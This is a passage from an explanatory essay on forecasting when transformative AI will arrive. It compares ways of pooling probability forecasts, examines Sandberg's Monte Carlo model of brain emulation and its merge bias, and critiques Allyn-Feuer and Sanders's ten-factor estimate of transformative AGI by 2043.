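The published figure is 27% because the staff averaged the fitted gamma curves, which don't pass exactly through the points in the table. For the same reason, the published figures for 2030 and 2100 are 8% and 54%, while averaging the table by hand gives 6% and 51%. Averaging the table's figures for 2030 couldn't give 8%, since one model gives 8% and the rest give less. At least one fitted curve must therefore lie above its model's own figure for 2030.

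The next table applies four rules to the figures for 2050. A weighted median is the value with half the weight on each side.

| Rule | Models by 2050 | Judgements by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of probabilities | 29% | 57% |
| Weighted geometric mean of odds | 24% | 57% |
| Weighted median | between 25% and 47% | 60% |
| Median with equal weights | 11% | 60% |

The judgements all lie between 40% and 63%, where averaging odds and averaging probabilities give nearly the same answer. The models' forecasts are further apart, so the choice of rule matters more. With the published weights, their weighted median isn't a single number, because biological anchors has exactly half the weight and every other model gives a lower figure. But the eight individual weights for biological anchors in the review's appendix average 0.52, which makes the weighted median 47%.

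Epoch AI cautioned that the combined forecast depends on the weights and even more on the method. For the 2050 figure, however, the weights matter more than the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging odds. Staff members gave biological anchors weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83. Averaging probabilities gives 16% by 2050 with the weights of the person who chose 0.14, and 41% with those of the person who chose 0.83. The caution is right for methods that combine dates. The insights-based model has a median after the year 3000, so its 3% weight alone adds at least 29 years to an average of the medians.

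### What each rule preserves and loses

Statisticians compared such rules long before anyone averaged AI timelines. Genest and Zidek surveyed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), which includes an extensive annotated bibliography. Almost four decades later, Elkin and Pettigrew concluded in *Opinion Pooling* that no single rule works for every occasion.

**Averaging probabilities** keeps the results consistent with one another. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example that can be adapted to timelines. Suppose three forecasters divide the future into three periods: before 2035, 2035 to 2050, and after 2050. Each puts 50% on a different period and 25% on each of the other two. By symmetry, each period should get a third, which is what averaging the probabilities gives. The geometric mean of the odds gives each period 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

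Scaling the three numbers up so they total 100% makes the chance of arrival before 2035 depend on whether someone also asked about the later periods. Pooling the cumulative probabilities for 2035 and 2050 also produces a valid forecast, but it gives the middle period 35% and the others 32.5% each, even though the forecasters' views are symmetrical. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) cites a theorem that explains why such fixes always have a drawback. With more than two possible outcomes, a weighted average of probabilities is the only rule that leaves unanimous opinions unchanged and makes the pooled chance of each event depend only on the chances forecasters gave that event.

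Averaging loses information when forecasters know different things. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two forecasters each find separate evidence that raises their probability to 75%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 3, so together they raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. The average is still 75%. This fault is general, as Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts*. A weighted average of different, well-calibrated forecasts is never itself well calibrated, and it lacks sharpness.

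Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging has a corresponding fault for whole distributions, which is that it tends to spread them out. They add that this partly explains why averaging does so well in practice, since many forecasters give ranges that are too narrow. Neither result counts against a mixture of models when the forecaster thinks that one model is right but doesn't know which. In that case there is no separate evidence to add up, and the wide spread correctly describes the forecaster's uncertainty.

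**The geometric mean of odds** has a different advantage. If everyone agrees on the strength of a new piece of evidence, the group gets the same answer whether it pools its forecasts before or after updating on that evidence. Statisticians call such a rule externally Bayesian. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 50% and 10%, or odds of 1 and 1/9, and new evidence multiplies the odds by 4. Pooling first gives odds of 1/3, and updating raises them to 4/3, or 57%. Updating first gives odds of 4 and 4/9, which also pool to 4/3. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) works out which rules have this property and when they reduce to a geometric average.

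With equal weights, averaging those two forecasters' probabilities gives 63% if the group averages before updating on the evidence and 55% if it averages afterwards. The evidence was more probable on the first forecaster's view, so the group should also raise that forecaster's weight from 50% to 66%, which brings the second result up to 63%. A mixture is therefore consistent over time as long as its weights change with the evidence.

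Dietrich and List recommend geometric averaging when people's opinions rest on shared information, and multiplying when they rest on private information. This supports the choice made for the five judgements, because the people who made them had mostly read the same public arguments about AI. If they had each found independent evidence, no kind of average would be right, because the pooled figure could lie outside the range of the individual ones. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two forecasters who both say 25%. Their pooled forecast should be 10% if they both started from 50%, but 50% if they both started from 10%.

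The same post also objects that one unreliable person can move a geometric mean of odds as far as they like by naming a tiny probability. A reader replied with a case where averaging probabilities does badly. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 20 million. In both examples, which rule works better depends on who the outlier is. Another reader simulated forecasters who had followed the same news up to different, unknown times. The geometric mean of odds usually did better there, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from people with later news. Commenters also reported that it had done better on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, although those results are weak evidence about a single event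 decades away.

**Averaging quantiles** means averaging the dates at which the curves reach the same percentage, which is Adamczewski's horizontal method. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) shows that this gives the same mean as the mixture but always a smaller variance. It also did better than the mixture on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. A later paper, *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, is less favourable. In 28 of the 49 expert-judgement studies it examined, a standard test would reject the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were statistically accurate.

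For AI timelines, very late dates are the larger problem. Averaging the medians of the five judgements gives 2045, the same as the published figure. But averaging the dates by which each reaches 90% probability gives 2140, whereas the published curve reaches 90% in 2107. One AI forecast's central estimate can be a thousand years later than the others, while inflation forecasts have no outliers that extreme.

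**The median** protects against outliers of every kind. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the probabilities at each date is equivalent to taking the median of the dates at each percentage. The median is also better calibrated than the average when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but it ignores how far the other forecasts are from it. With equal weights, the median of the five models is 11% by 2050, and it would still be 11% if biological anchors gave 95%.

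### Is brain emulation a separate route?

Daniel Eth, another reader of Sevilla's post, pointed out that one of the models in the mixture, brain emulation, is a different path to transformative AI. Emulation might still succeed if the other paths fail, so he doubted that a weighted average made sense. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as those based on historical rates, already implicitly include emulation. Eth answered that the paths were still basically alternatives, any one of which would be enough to produce transformative AI.

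There is a simple test of whether he was right. A new route to a goal can't make the goal less likely to be reached by a given date, if it takes nothing away from the other routes. In the mixture it does. Leaving out the emulation model and scaling up the other weights gives 6.5% by 2030, and including it lowers this to 6.3%, because emulation itself has only a 1% chance by then. A minimum behaves as it should. If biological anchors gives 47% by 2050, emulation gives 25% and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

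1 − 0.53 × 0.75 = 60%

This overstates the effect on the combined forecast. Sevilla's reply is correct for the three models based on historical rates, which estimate when AI or the next economic leap will arrive by any route, so they should keep their own figures. Biological anchors doesn't cover emulation, because it estimates the cost of training a model, and an emulation is copied from a scanned brain. Replacing its 47% with 60%, and dropping emulation as a separate model, raises the models' average probability of AI by 2050 from 29% to 36%.

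Even the 36% figure assumes that the emulation model's 25% is correct. The staff had given that model little weight because progress in AI had little to do with brain emulation and because its projections of computing power had not come true. Those doubts should lower the estimate for the emulation route itself. If a forecaster gives the emulation model a 20% chance of being right and thinks that otherwise emulation won't arrive by 2050, the chance of emulation by then is 5% (20% of 25%), and the average of the models rises only to about 30%. The objection is right about the structure, but with so little trust in the emulation model, it changes the answer by about a point.

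The two routes are also not independent. Cheaper computing would help both, so the chance that at least one succeeds is below 60%. Epoch AI also noted that if AI arrives by some other path, emulation will get less funding. That matters less for the date of the first success, because another route will already have succeeded by then. The review suggested treating the emulation model's forecast as a rough latest date for transformative AI if machine learning fails or proves very slow.

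### After years without the event

A timeline forecast goes out of date even if nobody changes their mind about the technology. Once a year has passed without the milestone, the probability on that year has to move to later dates. If the milestone hasn't arrived by date s, the updated chance of arrival by a later date t is

F(t | not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The combined judgements in the review gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 25% chance by 2030. If it hasn't arrived by 2025, the chance by 2030 becomes (25% − 10%) / 90%, or about 17%, so quoting the old 25% as a current forecast would overstate the chance by half. The chance by 2050 falls from 57% to 52%, and the median moves from 2045 to about 2049. This calculation uses only the fact that the milestone didn't arrive, though, and news about progress since 2022 may well justify an earlier date.

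In a mixture, both the curves and the weights have to change. Each model's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, scaled so that the new weights add up to 1. Models that put more probability on early arrival lose weight to models that put more on later arrival. Davidson's model similarly puts weights on several versions of itself and revises them as trials fail.

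For the five models in the review, waiting until 2030 would make little difference. They gave between 92% and 99% to no arrival by then, so the weight on biological anchors would fall only from 50% to 49%. Waiting until 2050 would matter more:

| Model | Weight in the review | Chance of no arrival by 2050 | Weight after no arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 53% | 37% |
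| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 89% | 35% |
| Phase transitions | 16% | 92% | 21% |
| Insights-based model | 3% | 92% | 4% |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 75% | 3% |

With the new weights, the chance of arrival between 2050 and 2100 is 31%. Updating each model's curve but keeping the old weights would give 37%, because biological anchors would still have half the weight even though its earlier predictions did worst.

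The geometric mean of odds has a reputation for handling new evidence well, but its result can also depend on whether the group pools or updates first. If one forecaster gives 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, another gives 40% and 60%, and 2030 passes without the event, pooling the cumulative probabilities and then updating gives 43% by 2050, while updating and then pooling gives 39%. The results differ because the forecasters disagree about how strongly the event's absence by 2030 counts against arrival by 2050, so the condition of shared evidence fails. The condition holds if the group instead pools the probabilities of the separate periods (before 2030, 2030 to 2050, and later) by taking geometric means and scaling them to total 100%. The event's absence by 2030 then rules out the first period for both forecasters, and the answer is 39% in either order. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem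 for Externally Bayesian Groups* defined the rule this way, over the whole distribution.

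## Waiting for the last requirement: Sandberg's brain emulation model

The whole brain emulation forecast in Epoch AI's average, where it had a weight of only 3%, is a maximum. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when a project could first emulate a human brain. He assumed that the project would need enough computing power at a price it could pay, a technology for scanning a whole brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Emulation has to wait for all three, so it arrives on the latest of three dates:

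T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

### The inputs

Sandberg's Monte Carlo model draws its inputs at random, and the hardware date takes the most steps to calculate. Nobody knows how finely a simulation has to reproduce the brain. Simulating the electrical signals in each part of a neuron might be enough, or it might be necessary to simulate proteins too, which would take far more computing. Sandberg drew the level of detail at random, centred near detailed electrical simulation, and worked out the computing that each level requires. He also drew the project's computing budget from a range of $1 million to $1 billion, making a budget of $1–10 million as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.

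To project future prices, Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to random samples of historical data on computing power per dollar. The curves rise steeply and then level off, because physical limits must eventually slow the trend. Their heights vary enormously, with a 90% range for 2100 of about 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar. The hardware date is the first year the budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time. If the curve levels off too low, the model gives no hardware date.

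Scanning and neuroscience start on the same date, at some point in the 30 years after 2014. On that date, researchers move from exploratory scans of small samples to an industrial effort to scan a whole brain. The time scanning then takes is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, and negative draws are made positive. The time for neuroscience has a standard deviation of 30 years, because success depends on funding, luck and whether the chosen methods suit a problem that nobody yet understands.

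In one scenario, hardware might be ready in 2048 and research might start in 2030, with scanning taking 12 years and neuroscience 31. Scanning is then ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2061, so emulation arrives in 2061, when the last requirement is met. Sandberg generated 100,000 such scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrives at all, the median arrival date is 2064. Emulation arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of them, by 2053 in a quarter, and by 2080 in three quarters.

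### Why the last date is later than the expected dates

It is tempting to skip the simulation, estimate an expected date for each requirement, and take the latest. This gives too early an answer. Suppose hardware is equally likely to arrive in 2050 or 2070, and neuroscience in 2035 or 2075. Their expected dates are 2060 and 2055, so the shortcut gives 2060. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

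| Hardware | Neuroscience | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2035 | 2050 |
| 2050 | 2075 | 2075 |
| 2070 | 2035 | 2070 |
| 2070 | 2075 | 2075 |

The later of the two dates averages 2067.5. A delay in either requirement delays the whole project, even if the other is met early.

The US Navy faced this problem in the late 1950s with PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), which its planners developed to schedule the Polaris missile programme. PERT finds the chain of tasks with the longest expected duration and uses that duration as the estimate for the whole project. It ignores the chance that a parallel chain will overrun. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017) recounts in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics* that PERT's creators knew this made their estimates too short.

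One of those creators soon published a correction. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the larger of two quantities that follow bell curves. If two dates have means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ, the expected later date is

E(max) = μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + aφ(α)

where a = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/a. Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and φ is the height of its curve.

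If two independent requirements each have an expected date of 2060 and a standard deviation of 15 years, the formula puts the expected date of the later one 8.5 years after 2060. If one of the expected dates is 2030 instead, the delay beyond 2060 is less than a year, because that requirement is rarely the last to be met. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* likewise warns of considerable bias when parallel chains have similar means and large variances.

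MacCrimmon and Ryavec measured PERT's errors in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964). They found errors of up to 33% in the expected duration in extreme cases, but under 5% or 10% in more realistic ones, according to Sullivan and Hayya's *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (1978). Forecasts of new technology are closer to the extreme cases, because the uncertainty about each requirement can run to decades. The same effect appears at a fixed date, when the probabilities of meeting each requirement by then are multiplied together. In an example from *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, by the US government's auditors, the GAO, three tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, but only a 22% chance of all doing so.

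### Which requirement came last

Across the four cases above, neuroscience has the earlier expected date but comes last in two. A simulation can record which requirement comes last in each run. Sandberg found that hardware was last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Schedulers call this share a task's criticality index, and Sullivan and Hayya advise managers to pay most attention to the tasks with the highest index.

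Which requirement is met last affects what the arrival of brain emulation would be like, even if the date is the same. If hardware is last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and people will have plenty of warning. The first human emulation will also be expensive. By construction, $1 million will then run at most one emulation, or only a thousandth of one if the project needed its full billion-dollar budget.

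If neuroscience is the last requirement met, the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after decades of little apparent progress. Computers would already be cheap, so a project might run many copies of an emulation from the start. When scanning or neuroscience is last, $1 million typically pays to run fewer than a thousand emulations, but in a quarter of these scenarios the number reaches several billion. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such extremes. If scanning is last, a few scanned brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

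A forecaster who knows only the median of 2064 cannot tell whether to watch chip prices or neuroscience journals. The share of runs in which each requirement comes last helps with that, but it doesn't show how much later that requirement arrives than the others. The gap between the last two dates in each run is also worth recording, because it is the most time anyone could save by speeding up the last requirement alone.

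### Dependence in the model

Because scanning and neuroscience share a start date, they tend to come early together or late together. Like any shared cause, this makes the last date earlier on average. In the four-case example, if hardware and neuroscience were always both early or both late, the average last date would fall from 2067.5 to 2062.5. The shared start date has less effect in the full model, where hardware is usually last.

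Sandberg also suggested that good scans are likely to speed up neuroscience, and better neuroscience to speed up scanning, a link he had not included in his model. This would bring emulation forward too, but the criticality shares limit the gain. If better scans brought neuroscience forward by five years in every run, the average arrival date would be at most 1.75 years earlier (35% of five years), because neuroscience was the last requirement in only 35% of runs. Delaying neuroscience by five years would make the average arrival date at least 1.75 years later, and more if neuroscience became the last requirement in runs where it wasn't before.

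The model also leaves out some effects of the level of detail. Detail affects only the hardware date in the model, but an emulation that has to follow proteins would also need finer scans and more biology. If the model included this link and kept the same average times for scanning and neuroscience, late dates for the different requirements would tend to occur in the same runs, and the last date would be somewhat earlier on average. If the finer scans added to the times already assumed, the last date would be later.

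Such links are often neglected. In *Research Notes for Chapter 16*, a companion to their scheduling textbook, Baker and Trietsch (2019) remark that until recently the literature glossed over correlation between tasks, although simulations don't require tasks to be independent.

### Runs in which emulation never arrives

The median of 2064 excludes the 20% of runs in which the price of computing stops falling before the project can afford enough of it. Including them lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%, and by 2080 from 75% to 60%. Linear interpolation between those two lower figures gives a 50% chance by about 2072.

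Earlier versions of the paper used an older set of computing prices, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. The table compares the two. The all-runs figures are the figures for successful runs multiplied by the share of runs that succeed, with linear interpolation between published points where necessary.

| | Newer price data | Older price data |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation never arrives | 20% | 51% |
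| Median, successful runs | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half, successful runs | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Chance before 2040, all runs | 2% | 5% |
| Chance by 2064, all runs | 40% | about 29% |
| Year with an even chance, all runs | about 2072 | none |
| Hardware last, successful runs | 56% | 32% |
| Hardware last or never sufficient, all runs | 65% | 67% |

The older data gives a median date five years earlier than the newer data. It also gives a higher chance of success before 2040, but its chance by 2064 is 11 percentage points lower, and more than half of its runs never succeed.

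Leaving out scenarios in which emulation never arrives can make a forecast look earlier when it has become more pessimistic. Suppose five equally likely scenarios have arrival dates of 2040, 2050, 2060, 2070 and 2080, so the median is 2060. If the price of computing levels off sooner and emulation never arrives in the last two, the median of the remaining three is 2050, ten years earlier, even though emulation doesn't arrive earlier in any scenario.

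The criticality shares have the same problem. Hardware is the obstacle in about two thirds of all runs with either set of prices, counting both the successful runs where it is the last requirement met and the runs where it blocks emulation permanently. The shares cover only the successful runs. With the older data, hardware is last in 32% of these and neuroscience in 51%, so neuroscience seems to have become the main obstacle, even though hardware permanently blocks emulation in 51% of all runs.

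Combining conditional forecasts makes the error worse. An equal mixture of the two successful-run curves gives about a 54% chance by 2064, while a mixture of the full curves gives 34%. Epoch AI's table used the conditional median of 2064 and an 88% chance by 2100, which is also conditional on success. Including the failed runs lowers that 88% to about 70%. This has little effect on an average that gives the model so little weight, but it would matter more in a maximum, where a failure in this part would mean the whole project fails.

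The simplest safeguard is to give "never" an infinite date in the simulation. The maximum of several dates is then infinite if any of them is, the minimum is the earliest finite date if there is one, and the median over all runs is correct. If at least half of the runs are infinite, the forecaster should report that there is no finite median instead of dropping those runs to get one.

Sandberg warned against treating his 20% as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible, since it covers only hardware. He left out the possibility that brains aren't computable, or that no scan can capture what matters. He thought nobody could estimate the probability of such obstacles, and that including them wouldn't change the arrival date if emulation is feasible. He was right about that conditional date, but someone who gives these obstacles a 30% chance, independent of the hardware,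 should put the total chance that emulation never arrives at 44%. This moves the year by which emulation has an even chance of arriving from about 2072 to about 2100.

### Does the cost of computing have a floor?

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Sandberg thanks for encouraging the model, objected to the price curves in an early version. In those curves, the cost of computing approached a permanent floor by about 2040, while the largest possible budget never grew. Hanson could easily believe that costs would fall more slowly, but not that they would soon stop falling for good. Brains compute cheaply and are probably far from the best possible design, so it would be odd if artificial computers could never match them. A budget that never grows also implies an end to economic growth.

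The current version of the paper includes an alternative in which computing power per dollar grows exponentially without limit. Every run eventually succeeds, but the median moves to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129, and hardware is usually the last requirement met. A single exponential follows the long-run trend but misses the faster growth after 2000. This alternative gives a 25% chance of emulation by 2101, compared with about 70% by 2100 in the main version, counting failed runs in the total.

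Hanson's objection to the 20% and 51% figures is strong, but the exponential alternative doesn't test it cleanly, because it changes the speed of progress as well as removing the floor. A better test would use a curve that follows the recent, faster growth and then slows without stopping. Sandberg was wary of joining curves in this way, since a modeller who can choose where the trend bends can get almost any rate of progress. He noted, though, that scanning and neuroscience would determine the date more often if growth were faster.

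### The requirements in 2025 and 2026

Recent assessments also put more emphasis on biology. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a lack of data as a more fundamental limit on brain models than hardware. The largest simulation so far covered 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has. According to Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, it took 14,012 graphics processors about ten hours to reproduce five minutes of activity.

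In his 2014 model, Sandberg counted only processing power because he expected storage to be sufficient many years earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the speed of connections between processors are now the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-scale brain simulations. The hardware date is therefore the date when the last of several components becomes sufficient, and a model that tracks only processing will tend to put it too early.

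**Scanning** has advanced far in small animals. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, and the cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A mouse brain is much harder. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image one and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of its neurons. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

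The 2014 model's ten-year average for scanning looks optimistic unless computers take over most of the correction. Jain and Lichtman argue in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that AI will drive much of the further progress in brain mapping. If so, AI is another shared cause that the model leaves out, since cheaper computing would help both the emulation hardware and the AI that processes the scans.

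The start date also needs updating. The largest rodent sample imaged at this resolution so far is about one cubic millimetre. If the industrial phase hadn't begun by 2026, and every year in the model's 30-year window was equally likely at the outset, the expected start moves from 2029 to 2035, which delays both scanning and neuroscience by six years.

**Neuroscience** has further to go. No method can yet record individual signals from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In mice, recordings cover about 2% of neurons, and Schons thinks robust whole-brain recordings may not be possible until late this century, if at all. The 2014 model did not separately require recording living brains, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as one of three core capabilities. Adding a requirement either leaves the date when all of them are met unchanged or makes it later. Researchers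 might not need such recordings if they could infer how neurons behave from their structure, but nobody can yet do that reliably.

It is also unsettled how much detail an emulation needs, which is the first random draw in each run. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memory depends mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but there was no consensus on which specific features or scales are critical.

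Small animal brains may be emulated much sooner than human ones. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as flies' brains, could arrive within the decade. *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (Muir 2026), an Allen Institute article, gives a similar estimate for a small animal and suggests that a human emulation might come "in our lifetime". That phrase is too vague to confirm or contradict a median of 2064.

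## Ten conditions by 2043: Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's product of probabilities

Sandberg's simulation draws a date for every requirement. A forecaster who only wants to know whether all the requirements will be met by a particular year can multiply probabilities instead. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. They gave each of ten conditions a probability and got a product of about 0.4%.

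The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and set the price limit at $25 an hour. An AI that outperformed every expert but cost $1,000 an hour would not qualify, and neither would a cheap one that could do office work but not plumbing. Their low probability of transformative AGI by 2043 is therefore compatible with rapid progress, and they expected "stunning advancements in AI" over the following 20 years.

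| Condition | Probability, given the conditions above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Manufacturers mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
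| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

### One point on the curve

The first five conditions work like Sandberg's requirements, so their product is the probability that the last of them is met by 2043. That single probability doesn't give a median or show whether missing the deadline would mean a delay of two years or a century. The paper also gives an estimate of 41% by 2100, so the median, if there is one, must be after 2100.

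The other five conditions concern delays, such as those caused by war, rather than milestones. A war that delays the work by three years changes the outcome only if everything would otherwise have been ready in the last three years before the deadline. A simulation of dates could add such delays directly, but a forecaster with a single deadline has to account for them in one probability. The 70% for wars should therefore be the chance that no war pushes the date past 2043, which is higher than the chance of no war at all.

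A fixed deadline creates a similar difficulty when one task must follow another. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum post that presented the paper, one of the paper's two authors said learning speed becomes a greater obstacle the later the algorithms arrive. If they came in 2038, only about four years would remain for training.

Suppose the algorithms arrive in time and are equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2038. If training has a 90% chance of finishing by 2043 when it starts in 2028 and a 20% chance when it starts in 2038, the factor for learning speed is 55%. A forecaster who considers only one start date can easily get this factor wrong.

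### Why the factors have to be conditional

For any three events, whether or not they are independent,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor after the first in this product must be the probability of its condition given that all the earlier ones have come true. The product therefore doesn't require the conditions to be independent, unlike the first section's formula for the maximum, which multiplied unconditional probabilities.

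In the earlier example of fast and slow progress, the arrival of the AI software engineer suggests that progress is fast, which raises the chance of the building robot from 30% to 42.5%. Multiplying by the unconditional 30% therefore understates the chance that both arrive.

With ten conditions the error becomes much larger. Suppose the fast and slow worlds are equally likely, and each condition has a 90% chance in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow one. Each condition then has an unconditional chance of 60%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The correct answer is 17%, about 29 times as high. Once the first condition is met, the chances of the next three, each given that the earlier ones were met, are 75%, 84% and 88%, because each success makes the slow world less likely.

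Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this, and assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. One of them said that their unconditional figures for some conditions were far lower. Conditioning can also reduce a factor. For example, they thought that a world on its way to transformative AGI would face greater risks from regulation, war and engineered pandemics.

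How much AI itself would help is harder to estimate. In a reply to another reader of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of the pair argued that an AGI can't speed up construction of the computers needed to train it, so the forecast could allow for help only from its predecessors, such as improved narrow AI or a human-level AGI that was expensive to run. From experience with both, the writer was fairly confident that these predecessors wouldn't cause explosive growth in the construction of factories and power plants.

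That is right about cause and effect, but a conditional probability also has to include what we would learn about the world from the earlier successes. If somebody has invented the algorithms and run them for under $25 an hour, investors have probably been spending heavily on chips for years, so the factor for chips and power should be higher even if no AGI has helped to build a factory. The paper's 46% may already include this effect, but readers can't confirm that from the number alone. The same problem affects every factor in a long product.

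### How much small changes matter

The ten factors have a geometric mean of about 58%, meaning that ten factors of 58% would give nearly the same product. Modest changes to that average have large effects:

| Average factor | Product of ten |
|---|---|
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 93% | about 50% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own probabilities and predicted that they would find it difficult to get above 10%. Exceeding 10% requires an average of at least 79% across the ten conditions. Halving the paper's chance of failure at each step would turn 60% into 80% and 16% into 58%, and would raise the product thirtyfold to 12%. The paper's own estimate for 2100 requires an average of 91%.

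The condition on running costs lowers the product more than any other single condition. If it were certain to be met, the product would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Certainty that regulation won't interfere would raise the product only to 0.6%, and removing all five kinds of derailment would raise it to 1.1%.

The demanding definition explains some of the gap between this forecast and others. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 20% chance by 2039, after allowing for the possibility of no AGI this century, but its definition left out physical work and allowed five times the cost of human labour. Removing the conditions on robots and running costs from the product raises it to only about 4% by 2043, so the rest of the gap must come from the other factors or from the method.

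### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky rejects the method. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry that quotes him, describes the error as listing stages leading to an outcome, assigning each a probability, and multiplying until the answer is small. The objection is that this can make almost any outcome look improbable, including ones that happen.

Its main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and so at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

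Trump's eventual victory is weak evidence against the method, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and critics remember the ones that did. Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in advance. The gap between Silver's 25% and the market's 75% is better evidence, because both are probabilities given that Trump had already passed four stages. Using the market's figure for only the last two stages would have tripled Silver's original product, from 1.6% to 4.7%.

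Silver understood conditional probability. Arbital's explanation is that people revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a longer version of the argument, also lists the failure to condition first. Conditioning properly in the AI forecast means imagining a world that already has fast-learning AGI algorithms at $25 an hour, and then asking how surprising cheap robots would be there.

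Another fault is to treat an optional stage as compulsory. Silver's final stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump had won enough delegates beforehand, so the fight never took place. People also tend to give middling probabilities when asked about a stage, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that when there are many stages, even slight underestimates of each probability make the product very low. If ten factors should each be 70% but a forecaster puts them all at 58%, the product is too low by a factor of more than six.

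None of this makes the multiplication invalid. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities will almost inevitably give a low result, so they checked their list for the two main faults: omitting possible routes to AGI and failing to condition each probability fully on the earlier steps. They said they had chosen generic steps compatible with many kinds of algorithm. Their one firm assumption about the technology was that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on electrically powered semiconductor chips from expensive factories.

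### Does AGI need all ten?

A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* called its argument "unnecessarily conjunctive" because success in one area can make up for failure in another. The commenter compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above its mean. Requiring every number to be above its own mean gives 1 in 32, but the true chance is 1 in 2 because a high number can offset a low one.

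One of the pair answered that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. This accounts for dependence between the conditions but not for substitution. Even if the conditional probabilities are correct, their product is the chance that all ten conditions hold, which is too low an estimate if transformative AGI could arrive without some of them. Better algorithms, for instance, might reduce the number of chips and power stations required.

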